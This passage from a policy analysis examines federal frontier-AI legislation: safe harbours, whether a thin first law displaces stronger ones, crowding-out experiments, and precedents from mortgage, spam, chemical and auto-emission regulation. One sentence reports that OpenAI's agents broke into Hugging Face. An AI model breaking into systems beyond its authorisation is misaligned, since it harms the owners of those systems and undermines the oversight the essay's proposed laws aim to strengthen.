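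The reduced damages in the last column match the better alternative in both rows. With strong courts, the safeguard still saves $12 million, and with weak courts, the audit lowers expected damages from $10 million to $4.8 million. But the discount works in both cases only if it is between 37.5 and 50 percent, and Congress would not have the figures to calculate that range. The example still suggests that partial protection is safer than immunity when nobody knows how well lawsuits will work.

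The argument for a safe harbour also assumes that the audit is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire auditors, so Congress would be giving up lawsuits in return for something it had already mandated. It might still do so to win votes, or to encourage companies to be more open with their auditors, but those are weaker reasons than persuading companies to be audited in the first place.

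If Congress still wants a safe harbour, it could offer one only to companies that do more than the law requires. It could also use a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff can rebut, and deny that presumption to any company that hid something from the auditor. Companies would then still have some reason to fix dangers that the audit missed.

None of these designs works well for the largest catastrophes. A company cannot pay damages beyond what it owns and what its insurers will cover, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm is big enough to bankrupt it. The October panel discussed mandatory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which created an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents. That would help compensate victims, and insurers might require developers to take precautions before covering them. But insurers would have to set premiums for a kind of disaster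 that has never happened.

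## Whether a weak first law makes a stronger one less likely

A weak federal law could make a stronger one less likely even if it left every state law and lawsuit untouched. A savings clause would not prevent this political displacement, because there is not yet a stronger law for it to preserve.

The effect of a weak first law on the chances of a stronger one is hard to observe. If the country still has no stronger law in 2030, critics of the weak law can say that it satisfied the public, and its supporters can say that a stronger one never had the votes. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on environmental policy and from the short history of state AI laws, which support somewhat different conclusions.

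### The argument that weak rules are as bad as none

In June 2025, while Congress was still debating the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that its defeat would not end the danger. They help run the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much stricter control of the AI industry. They expected companies to fall back on a mild federal law, and argued that such a law could be as harmful as having none. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

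1. When the public starts to demand rules, companies stop opposing regulation in general and endorse a weak version of it.
2. The weak version looks like a sensible compromise next to calls for no rules at all.
3. Once it passes, it "serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior", and business continues as usual.
4. The same law stops states from adding stricter requirements.

The fourth step in the argument is legal displacement, which a federal floor would avoid. With a floor, the argument depends on the third step, that a weak law makes the industry look properly supervised and so reduces demand for more supervision.

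Brennan and colleagues' main example is facial recognition. In 2019 a growing number of people wanted to ban its use in policing, and several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. According to Brennan and colleagues, the law prescribed optional audits and consultation, while many advocates had wanted to ban police use altogether. The example fits political displacement well, since the weak law did not come from Congress and did not override a stronger state ban. But it doesn't show that Washington would otherwise have passed a ban, and if a ban never had enough votes, the weak law didn't displace one.

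They also point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI called regulation "essential" before Congress and, fifteen months later, was lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. This is decent evidence that a company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to which bills it will accept. It is weaker evidence that the support was a tactic, because someone can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill.

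A company might back a thin baseline because it already does what the law requires, wants to bind a careless competitor, or fears a stricter law. Economists had to explain a similar choice when polluters began to volunteer for environmental programs, a change that Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* called "strange, if not downright suspicious". One innocent explanation was that pollution is often a sign of waste, so cutting it also cuts costs. Whether a company later fights a stronger law is better evidence of its motives than its support for the weak one.

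The AI Now argument is also too weak to show that a thin baseline is "as bad as none." The same essay calls disclosure necessary and urgent, so its writers evidently think it has some value. A thin baseline is as bad as no law only if it prevents something worth at least as much as the disclosure it brings.

Their alternative covers much more than frontier safety. They propose bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and during deployment, limits on the collection of personal data, and antitrust enforcement. A federal law about catastrophic risk would barely address most of these subjects. It could reduce demand for action on them, but only if voters see "AI regulation" as a single task that Congress has completed.

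### A framework that nobody updates

Bullock's argument is different. He mostly admired the framework in the June draft, but feared that the draft would lock in a 2026 framework while the risks kept growing. This argument depends largely on preemption, because a federal ceiling would move the job of updating AI law from the states, which do it quickly, to Congress, which does it slowly. Under a federal floor, the states could keep updating their laws, and the only remaining concern would be how slowly Congress acts.

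The inertia that would keep Congress from strengthening a weak law also keeps it from passing a strong one today. Lock-in is therefore a reason against a weak first law only if that law would make Congress less likely to pass a stronger one than if there were no law at all.

A weak first law could make a stronger one less likely if Congress rarely legislates on AI. Suppose it will pass only one major AI law in the next ten years. Passing a thin baseline in 2027 would then do great harm if a serious incident in 2028 would otherwise have led to a demanding law. But if Congress can return to the subject whenever it has the votes, the thin baseline does little harm, because the incident would lead to an amendment. Bullock leans toward the second view, arguing that a later administration could use powers that the present one neglects.

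Critics also need to say which stronger law they expect to lose. When a group of House Democrats said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", Bullock asked which bill did. He found most other federal AI bills notably inoffensive, such as those that would convene a process to consider developing another process for voluntary incident reports. He made exceptions for a few, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

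More ambitious bills have appeared since, from Bernie Sanders's proposed pause to Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, but they all face the same filibuster and President. A thin baseline passed in 2027 would therefore displace little at the federal level for the next two years. The harm would come later, perhaps in 2029 under a new president, if Congress then treated AI safety as settled.

### Why a small concession can end a campaign

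*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses an economic model to explain how a modest improvement can stop a larger one. In the model, companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation. Consumers who want regulation have to spend time and money on political action, and they may still lose. If a company gives them part of what they want in advance, the rest may no longer be worth fighting for.

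In a simplified version, people campaign for a strong law if

chance of success × (value of the strong law − value of present protection) > cost of the campaign.

Suppose that a strong law is worth 6 and present protection is worth 1. A campaign for the strong law takes resources worth 2 and succeeds half the time. The expected gain is 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5, which is more than 2, so people campaign. If the industry then offers a concession that raises present protection to 3, the expected gain falls to 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 1.5, and the campaign stops because the gain is now less than 2.

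Without the concession, the country had an even chance of ending up with a protection level of 6 or 1, for an average of 3.5. With the concession, it is certain to have 3, so expected protection has fallen even though everything the industry did was an improvement.

The campaigners, however, are better off. Without the concession, they ended up with 1.5, which is 3.5 minus the 2 they spent. Now they have 3 and spend nothing. More generally, if a campaign was worth its cost, any real concession large enough to end it leaves the campaigners at least as well off as before.

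The industry also doesn't need to go as high as 3. At a protection level of 2, the expected gain is exactly 2 and people are indifferent, so any level slightly above 2 is enough. Expected protection would then fall from 3.5 to about 2.

Whether this is a bad outcome depends on who else is affected. If everyone who would benefit from the law also shares the cost of campaigning for it, there is little reason to object. But a few advocacy groups and their donors pay for most campaigns, while a frontier safety law would protect hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Those people are worse off when the campaign stops, and they have no say in the decision to stop it.

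The result also assumes that the concession is real. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes this point about voluntary corporate programs. These can have benefits even when they crowd out regulation, but only if the company is not merely "greenwashing". Suppose a law raises protection from 1 to just 1.2, but people believe it is worth 3. They stop campaigning, as they would after a real concession, but get almost nothing in return.

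| | Actual protection | Protection people think they have | Gain they expect from a campaign | Expected protection in the end | Campaigners' result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Real concession | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Oversold concession | 1.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last row is close to what AI Now fears, with a weak law about as bad as none and even the campaigners losing. The row also shows that a very thin law does little political harm if people judge its value accurately, because at a true value of 1.2 the expected gain is still 2.4 and the campaign continues. A thin baseline is most likely to displace a stronger law when it is fairly good or looks much better than it is.

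Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies released less when membership grew. So companies seem to make concessions under pressure, but this evidence does not show how often the concessions prevented a law.

The model is about voluntary restraint, but a thin statute could reduce pressure for a stronger law in the same way, and perhaps more effectively. A company can abandon a voluntary promise once pressure eases, so campaigners have reason to stay alert. Because a statute is harder to undo, they can rely on it more and have more reason to stop campaigning.

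A weak first law may also delay a stronger one rather than prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of activists, companies and a regulator, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years is tolerable for many environmental problems, but people who expect dangerous AI models within two or three years would consider it too long.

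### Experiments on voluntary programs and a carbon tax

Researchers can test political displacement directly by showing some people a weak measure and then asking everyone whether they support a strong one. If support is lower among those shown the weak measure, psychologists call the effect crowding out or negative spillover. Raimi (2022) describes this concern in climate policy, where critics fear that easy behavioral measures, which achieve only a fraction of what a carbon tax could, may reduce public support for the tax.

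In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described to voters, environmental activists and government officials voluntary programs in which companies limited their own environmental damage, then measured how much each group still wanted the government to regulate. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules. The results for activists and officials matter most here, because these groups would have to notice that a program was inadequate.

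The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. That counts against a thin federal baseline, which would bind all the large frontier developers by law. Voluntary schemes have holdouts, which campaigners can cite as a reason for stronger rules. Under a federal law, even a company like xAI, with its cursory safety framework, would count as regulated.

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments that come even closer to the question, because their weak measure was a government rule. This "nudge", which would cost people almost nothing, required large electricity providers to enroll customers in green energy plans unless they opted out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have to choose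 between the two.

In later experiments, the researchers gave everyone both decisions and varied only the order. They also asked about retirement savings, with automatic enrollment in a savings plan as the nudge and a larger Social Security tax as the strong measure.

| Participants in the comparison | Strong measure | Support when considered alone or first | Support with the nudge available or considered first | Significant at the 5% level |
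|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 recruited online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 recruited online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| 399 told that the tax would raise everyday costs | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
| 402 told the same | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 409 recruited online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 401 recruited online | Social Security tax | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
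| 320 alumni of the same school | Social Security tax | 64% | 54% | No |
| 379 recruited online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the strong measure fell in all nine comparisons, by about 8 to 19 percentage points. Chance could explain four of the smaller drops individually, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. The alumni were also hardly naive about policy, since more than half had held a job in which they influenced it.

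Pairing the carbon tax with the unrelated retirement nudge did not change support for the tax, which was 44 percent either way. So people were reacting to a weak measure that addressed the same problem as the tax, not simply tiring of new policies. If this carries over to AI, a law on catastrophic risk would mainly reduce support for stronger laws on catastrophic risk, and would have much less effect on support for bills about chatbots and children. That assumes voters treat these as separate problems, as the frontier laws do.

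Considering the nudge first reduced support for the tax, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 60 percent among participants who considered the nudge first without either message. It was 72 percent among those told that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and 73 percent among those told that the carbon tax revenue could be used to lower other taxes. Neither message made people like the nudge less. So at least some of the crowding out came from people overestimating what the weak measure could do, as with the oversold concession in the model.

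People answered these hypothetical questions minutes after reading about both policies. If a thin AI law passed in 2027 and a stronger bill came up in 2029, many voters would have forgotten the first law by then, but lobbyists would remind legislators that the industry was already regulated.

There is also reason to expect a smaller effect for AI. A carbon tax costs voters money, so they have a motive to believe that a painless policy would be enough. A demanding frontier AI law would mainly cost a few very large companies, so most voters would have less need for an excuse to avoid it. Members of Congress who expect those companies to campaign against them might still want one.

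In the experiments, public support fell by about 12 to 42 percent in relative terms. In the worked example that compared floors and ceilings, a floor was still worth having if it cut the states' chance of passing a stronger law by almost half, and even the largest drop falls within that margin. But a loss of public support does not necessarily lower the chance of passage by the same proportion. A bill with 80 percent support can lose 10 points and keep its majority, while a bill one vote short of a majority has no support to spare.

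Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of how people respond when companies announce that they are changing their practices. Such announcements might reduce support for legislation by making the problem seem under control, or increase it by drawing attention to the need for regulation. The studies found that they can increase support, although the effect differed with people's politics.

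This is plausible for AI too. A voter who has never thought about AI helping to build a biological weapon may start to worry on learning that Congress has made companies plan for it. The two findings are compatible if a weak measure worries people who had not noticed the problem and reassures people who had. AI weighed on more than half of voters in the exit poll, so the group that has already noticed is probably larger now, in late 2026, than it was a year ago.

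An experiment on AI policy could settle some of this. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that Congress had just passed a law requiring safety plans and incident reports, then ask everyone whether officials should have the power to stop an AI release. They could also tell some of that half that no official checks whether the plans are any good. If hearing about the law lowered support for that power and the added detail restored it, the problem would be that the law had been oversold. If support stayed low, people would be deciding that the thin law was enough for them.

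### How a first law can make the next one easier

The opposing theory is that weak laws make strong ones easier to pass. Michael Pahle and other climate policy researchers call this policy sequencing. A government starts with a measure it can pass, which then removes some of the obstacles to a stricter one. The first measure gives an agency staff and experience, produces data about the problem, and creates groups with an interest in keeping and extending the policy.

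A thin AI baseline could do each of these things to some degree. An office that reads incident reports would learn which failures are common. If one kind of failure kept recurring, its staff could give Congress a list of cases, whereas Congress now hears warnings from campaigners. Licensed auditors would become a small industry with a reason to defend audits, though they might prefer audits that their customers don't mind. A developer that had spent heavily on safety might want the law to require the same of its rivals.

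The campaign model can accommodate this theory. The earlier example assumed that a concession changes only the present level of protection, not the campaign's chance of success or its cost. Suppose the thin law raises protection to 3 and its incident reports raise the chance of winning a strong law from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected gain is then 0.7 × (6 − 3) = 2.1, just above the cost of 2, so the campaign continues. Expected protection rises to 5.1, compared with 3.5 if the thin law had never passed. Halving the campaign's cost instead would also keep it going.

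The two theories disagree about whether a first law does more to make the next campaign easier or to make the next law seem less necessary. The answer probably depends on what the first law contains. A duty to post a safety plan on a website requires no new officials and produces little information that the company did not choose to release. Incident reports, audits and the power to write rules would bring in officials and produce much more information. The thinnest laws are therefore the least likely to lead to stronger ones, even if they also do little to reduce demand for them.

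A law can also create supporters for the wrong approach. Companies that have built their compliance departments around one set of rules will resist replacing it, and the agency may become attached to its own methods. Bullock's lock-in argument and Pahle's sequencing argument both start from the fact that a law changes later politics.

### What followed California's first law

State AI laws since 2024 seem to show sequencing, in which stronger laws follow a weak first one. Within about a year of California's light-touch SB 53, New York and Illinois had laws that were stricter in places. We would not expect this if a weak law ended the demand for stronger ones.

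Bullock writes that all three laws were meant as a foundation, not a "stable end state". That may have helped, because legislators who describe a law as a first step make it harder for opponents to claim later that the issue is settled.

But most of this progress took place in different states, so it is a weak test of political displacement, which is supposed to happen when people believe a law has dealt with their problem. A California statute gives Illinois voters little reason to believe that, but it gives Illinois legislators a text to copy and improve. If Congress passed a law, the only other American legislatures that could improve on it would be those of the states, and they could do so only if the federal law set a floor that states were allowed to exceed.

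California is a better test, because the legislature that passed SB 53 also passed two laws on auditors in 2026. This is evidence against the strongest form of the displacement argument, but it covers only one state over one year, and the alarm over Mythos came in the middle of that year. Nobody can say how much of the new legislation was due to SB 53 and how much to Mythos.

A critic could also argue that SB 53 made a stronger California law less likely, because it may have satisfied some of the people who would otherwise have tried to revive SB 1047, the broader bill Newsom vetoed. Two years after that veto, the state's laws have grown from a low starting point but still mainly require disclosure and incident reporting, with some attention to auditors. However, SB 53 came after the first campaign had failed, so it could only have displaced a second attempt, with the same governor still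 in office.

Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a milder one. A strong first law can attract enough opposition to get it replaced, which favors starting with a weaker one. But the Justice Department's lawsuit was part of that opposition, so Colorado's retreat may be better evidence about the current administration than about whether to pass a weaker law first.

### What the federal drafts can show

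The federal proposals have also changed substantially, even though none has become law. State laws clearly contributed. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. A thin state law became the starting point for a more demanding federal bill, much as the sequencing theory would predict.

The changes after June are harder to interpret. The sponsors narrowed preemption in July, and in November Trahan proposed a floor. People who objected to the June draft kept campaigning even though they had been offered something, which suggests that the offer was too small to end their campaign or that they valued a stronger law highly. But their responses to successive drafts can't test political displacement, which is a claim about what happens after a bill passes, when sponsors stop collecting comments and members of Congress can tell voters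 that they have acted.

The bill did not get stronger in every respect. The June draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who warned the government about a serious danger that broke no law. Bullock considered this a serious defect, since legal work on frontier models could endanger the public, and state laws already protected employees who reported violations. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act, the second text, has no whistleblower section, so it offers employees less protection than the June draft did.

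The voluntary review scheme the White House set up in early June is a rough real-world version of the experiments on private regulation. Members of Congress could have pointed to it and said that the government was dealing with the problem, but they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July and several tougher bills in the autumn. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which probably sustained the demand for legislation more than the voluntary scheme reduced it.

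Events like these may limit how long displacement lasts. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap*, a commentary by Alan Shark of George Mason University, describes a cycle in which companies deploy AI quickly, people suffer harm that makes headlines, the public turns against the technology, and legislators overcorrect. He expects this if the federal government blocks state safeguards without clear and enforceable rules of its own. In the campaign model, the campaign starts again after a visible disaster because people either value a strong law more or think less of the protection they have.

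That is some comfort if the first disaster is small. But the frontier laws exist to prevent catastrophes. If Congress strengthens the law only after a catastrophe, the system has already failed at its main task, even if the new law is excellent.

### Drafting a first law that does not look like the last

The carbon tax experiments suggest that sponsors of a thin baseline can make it less likely to displace a stronger law by being frank about its limits. They could require every published safety framework to carry a short notice that no official has judged the model to be safe. In the experiments, information of this kind restored support for the strong measure without reducing support for the weak one. However, politicians usually prefer to describe their bills as solutions. Campaigners would want the notice because it could sustain support for a stronger law, and developers would dislike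 it for the same reason.

Congress could also require a yearly public summary of incident reports, with details removed where they would help an attacker. If the reports stay inside a government office, officials can learn from them, but nobody outside can use them to argue for a stronger law. A public summary would let campaigners and journalists show what the baseline had failed to prevent.

The order of votes might matter too. People who considered the carbon tax first still supported the nudge, so supporters of stronger rules could ask for a vote on their amendment before the vote on the thin bill. They might well lose, but members would have publicly rejected a specific protection, making it harder for them to say later that the thin bill had covered everything.

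A fixed date for Congress to revisit the law would help with lock-in. A sunset clause on preemption would set one, but a federal floor does not preempt stronger state laws, so it has no such preemption to expire. Congress would need another deadline, such as a required committee hearing on whether the duties still match the models. That is much weaker, because a committee can hold a hearing and do nothing. Under a floor, continued pressure would have to come from the states, as it did from Illinois after California.

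## What earlier federal standards did to stronger rules

Congress and federal agencies have set national standards before in fields where some states had stricter rules. Four of those standards, on mortgages, junk email, chemicals and car exhaust, are old enough for researchers to see what happened next, but it is harder to tell how much of it the federal standard caused. Researchers had the best chance of measuring this with mortgages, because the federal rule exempted some lenders from state law but not others.

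### The 2004 rule on mortgages

In 1994 Congress set a thin federal baseline for risky mortgages. It restricted the terms of very expensive home loans, but set the price thresholds so high that the restrictions covered just 1 percent of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), according to Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*. States could pass stronger laws. North Carolina did so in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had such laws. Many of these laws limited penalties for paying off a loan early or required lenders to check that a borrower could repay.

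This weak federal floor did not prevent stronger state laws, although the first came five years later. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) counts eight states whose laws covered no more loans than the federal act did. Several of those states passed their laws to preempt stricter city ordinances.

In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. In its announcement (OCC, 2004), the agency argued that multiple state standards imposed "unnecessary and excessively costly burdens" and that there was "scant evidence" of abusive lending by regulated banks. It replaced the state laws with two short standards. Under *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (OCC, 2004), a bank could not make a consumer loan based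 mainly on what the home would fetch in a foreclosure, without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and it could not engage in unfair or deceptive practices, which federal law already prohibited. Consumer groups told the agency that these standards were not enough.

The result was a thin federal ceiling, imposed by a regulator rather than Congress. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, so researchers could compare them with the national banks.

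Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. They compared national banks with independent companies, states that had strong laws with states that had none, and loans made before the rule with those made after it. They checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, adjusting for factors such as credit scores and local house prices.

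The result is clearest for fixed-rate refinancing, in which a borrower replaces an old mortgage with a new one. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in a state with a strong law than in a state without one. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower. Loans from the independent companies showed some of the same change, which suggests the market was getting worse for everyone. After allowing for that, Ding and colleagues estimate that preemption raised the odds of default by about 20 percent.

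They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, and none on loans to buy a home. The lack of effect on home-purchase loans makes sense, because most state laws were stricter on refinancing, and North Carolina's covered nothing else. The result for adjustable-rate refinancing is harder to explain, because adjustable-rate loans were much riskier. It also does not match the later journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), which describes the results as "most robust" for adjustable-rate refinancing. In both versions exempted loans got relatively worse, but the finding moved from one kind of loan to another, which is a reason not to rely much on the 20 percent figure.

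The sample is also limited to loans that lenders had sold to private investors and that were still active in December 2006, so it misses borrowers who defaulted or refinanced earlier.

A second study, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), examined what lenders offered. It compared lenders in the same county in the same month, so that a local surge in demand for credit would not distort the result. By its most conservative estimate, national banks became about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty. The average credit score of the banks' borrowers fell by 40 points.

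They also found that the rule changed the behavior of lenders it did not cover. State law still barred those lenders from some risky terms, so they turned to others that it allowed. They became 7 percent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 percent more likely to make loans that began with interest-only payments. This happened only where national banks had a large share of the market. In the more competitive counties, these lenders' loans were also 3.5 percent more likely to default. The 2019 journal version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, also reports the increase in prepayment penalties and competitors' response.

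If the federal rule led independent companies to take more risks, they are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Ding and colleagues would then have understated the rule's effect, because they treated the independents' deterioration as part of the general market trend.

The damage from preemption showed up only in the recession. Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties where national banks made many of the loans with counties where they made few, within states with strong laws. They estimate that preemption raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. They also estimate that it reduced late payments by about 30 percent during the boom, when borrowers who got into trouble could borrow more, and increased them by a similar amount in the recession. An official who reviewed the rule in 2006 could have concluded from the payment data that it was a success.

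### What the mortgage rule did not cause

In 2010 Phil Angelides, chairman of the federal commission investigating the financial crisis, told the bank regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands" (Medill, 2010). John Dugan, who then headed the OCC, replied in his testimony that national banks and their subsidiaries made only 10.6 percent of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007 (Dugan, 2010, *Statement of John C. Dugan*). Lenders subject to state authority made 72 percent of subprime and other non-prime loans. Of the national banks' non-prime loans, 22 percent entered foreclosure, compared with 25.7 percent for the whole market.

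Dugan also pointed out that HSBC, Citigroup and Wells Fargo owned national banks but did most of their subprime lending through affiliates that had to obey state law. They could have moved that business into the banks if escaping state law had been valuable enough. But Ding and colleagues note that JP Morgan and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule. In states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans that were exempt rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007, although that figure includes federally chartered savings institutions, which another agency had exempted in 1996.

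Dugan's figures are good evidence against the claim that preemption caused the crisis. A 20 percent rise in the odds of default on a tenth of subprime loans would increase total defaults by only about 2 percent. But the figures don't address the narrower claim that the rule made the exempted loans worse, and they leave out indirect effects. Di Maggio and Kermani attribute 20 to 30 percent of the rise in house prices to the extra lending, because the first new borrowers bid up prices, which let other people borrow more against their homes. American Banker's *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis* adds that large national banks, along with savings institutions and securities firms, supplied most of the money for subprime and similar loans. One form of that funding was short-term credit to subprime lenders, and Dugan said national banks provided about $33 billion of a total of more than $200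 billion.

Congress strengthened federal law in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, six and a half years after the OCC's rule and after millions of people had lost their homes. The Act made preemption harder for the OCC to justify, ended it for the subsidiaries of national banks, required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and created a consumer bureau. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) says that Congress had failed to act against predatory lending from 1995 through the whole subprime boom.

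### Junk email and the law that never took effect

By 2003 more than thirty states had laws on unsolicited commercial email. California's 1998 law let companies send it if they labeled it "ADV:" and gave recipients a way to stop it. In September 2003 the state replaced that law with a consent rule, as FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law* explains. From 1 January 2004, advertisers would have needed a recipient's express consent or an existing business relationship. Individuals could sue, and senders faced penalties from $1,000 per email to $1 million per campaign, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003).

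In response, marketers "aggressively lobbied Congress" to override the most disruptive parts of the California law before it took effect, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003). President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it came into force on the day California's rule would have. This is the clearest of the four cases of companies asking for a federal law to escape a stricter state one.

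The federal anti-spam act let companies email people who had never agreed to it, as long as each message had an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108–187* (2003) defines "affirmative consent" but does not require ordinary advertisers to get it. States kept their laws against false or deceptive messages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003) points out that individuals could not sue under the act, although they could under the laws of 23 states. The act left enforcement to federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers.

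Most spammers ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reported that MX Logic, an email security company, checked 10,000 unsolicited commercial messages every week in 2004 and found that 97 percent did not comply. Compliance was lowest in July, at 0.54 percent, and reached 7 percent in December. iTnews' *Spam proliferates despite year-old CAN-SPAM Act* reported that spam made up 77 percent of the email MX Logic handled that year. The company sold spam filters, so it had some reason to exaggerate the problem, but its figures are too extreme for that to matter much.

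Established companies did better, but JupiterResearch tracked more than fifty leading email marketers and found that over a third of their offers still broke the law, according to Daily Research News' *E-Marketers Taking Risks with New Spam Laws* (2004). Only 64 percent of the messages included the required street address, which is very easy to add.

The act did give prosecutors and companies grounds for legal action. In 2008, a federal court awarded Facebook $873 million against a single spammer, though Facebook did not expect to collect it. The Federal Trade Commission's largest penalty under the act was $2.95 million, against the security company Verkada in 2024.

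California's rule may not have worked better. A spammer who hid his identity to avoid a federal opt-out rule would have hidden it from California too, and Europeans kept receiving plenty of spam after the European Union began requiring consent in late 2003. A consent requirement would have had more effect on ordinary retailers, which have an address and can be sued. California residents lost the right to refuse those companies' mail in advance, and the chance to find out how much private lawsuits could have achieved against other senders.

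Congress has not strengthened the act in the 23 years since, and the Federal Trade Commission kept its rules under the act unchanged after reviewing them in 2019. The weak law may have blocked a stronger one, but spam filters also improved so much that most people stopped seeing the problem.

### Forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, states had few general chemical laws for it to displace. The act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict or ban any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". But it left some 62,000 chemicals already in use on the market without a safety review, and companies could introduce new ones without submitting a basic set of safety tests. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection.

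The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction on a chemical, which made it hard to ban even asbestos. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on nearly all asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. After ten years of work failed to justify banning a known carcinogen, officials had little reason to try with other substances. In its first four decades, the act led to restrictions on only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. One of the five was PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had banned by name in the act itself, and that specific instruction achieved more than the broad power the EPA had to defend in court.

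The 1976 act overrode state restrictions on a chemical only after the EPA had acted on the same risk, and even then a state could usually ban the chemical's use. Because the EPA rarely acted, the law set a very thin baseline. States eventually filled part of the gap. In 1986 California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States began banning certain flame retardants in 2003, and later the plastic ingredient BPA in baby bottles. In 2008 Washington and Maine passed broader laws on chemicals in children's products.

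Injured workers won so much money in lawsuits that most American manufacturers stopped using asbestos, even though a court had overturned most of the federal ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the ban was issued, had not blocked those lawsuits.

By the 2010s chemical companies faced different rules in different states and customers who no longer trusted federal review, so their main trade group supported a stronger federal law. The reform passed the House 403 to 12 and became law in June 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test, required the EPA to decide whether each new chemical is safe before it reaches the market, and set deadlines for reviewing existing ones. In return, industry got wider preemption. Once the EPA sets the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot impose new restrictions on it until the review ends. If the agency decides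 that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, that decision overrides state restrictions.

This was close to the exchange in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but the chemicals law protected states in two ways that the AI bill does not. The law kept state restrictions imposed before 22 April 2016. It also ended the freeze on new state restrictions once the EPA's review deadline passed, even if the review was unfinished. This precaution proved sensible, because the EPA missed most of its early deadlines.

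In March 2024 the EPA used the reform to ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States, 35 years after it first tried to ban the material.

People who fear political displacement can point to the forty years between the two laws. But the 1976 act didn't stop states from acting, and nobody can know whether Congress would have passed a better law in 1985 if it had passed none in 1976. The delay does count against the hope that a weak law will soon lead to a stronger one. The EPA had staff, experience and a public failure to learn from, but these weren't enough to produce a stronger law until state laws gave industry a reason to want a change.

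### California's exception for car exhaust

In 1966 California set the country's first limits on tailpipe pollution. Carmakers feared that every state would write its own, and in 1967 Congress barred every state except California from regulating emissions from new cars. California could keep stricter standards if the federal government granted it a waiver. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, as long as they copied them exactly.

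A carmaker never faces more than two sets of rules, the federal standards and California's. Seventeen other states eventually adopted at least some of California's standards, and together with California they account for about 40 percent of new car sales.

The waiver system also lets California decide which law is more protective, comparing its standards as a whole with the federal ones. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific defects, such as an arbitrary judgment by California.

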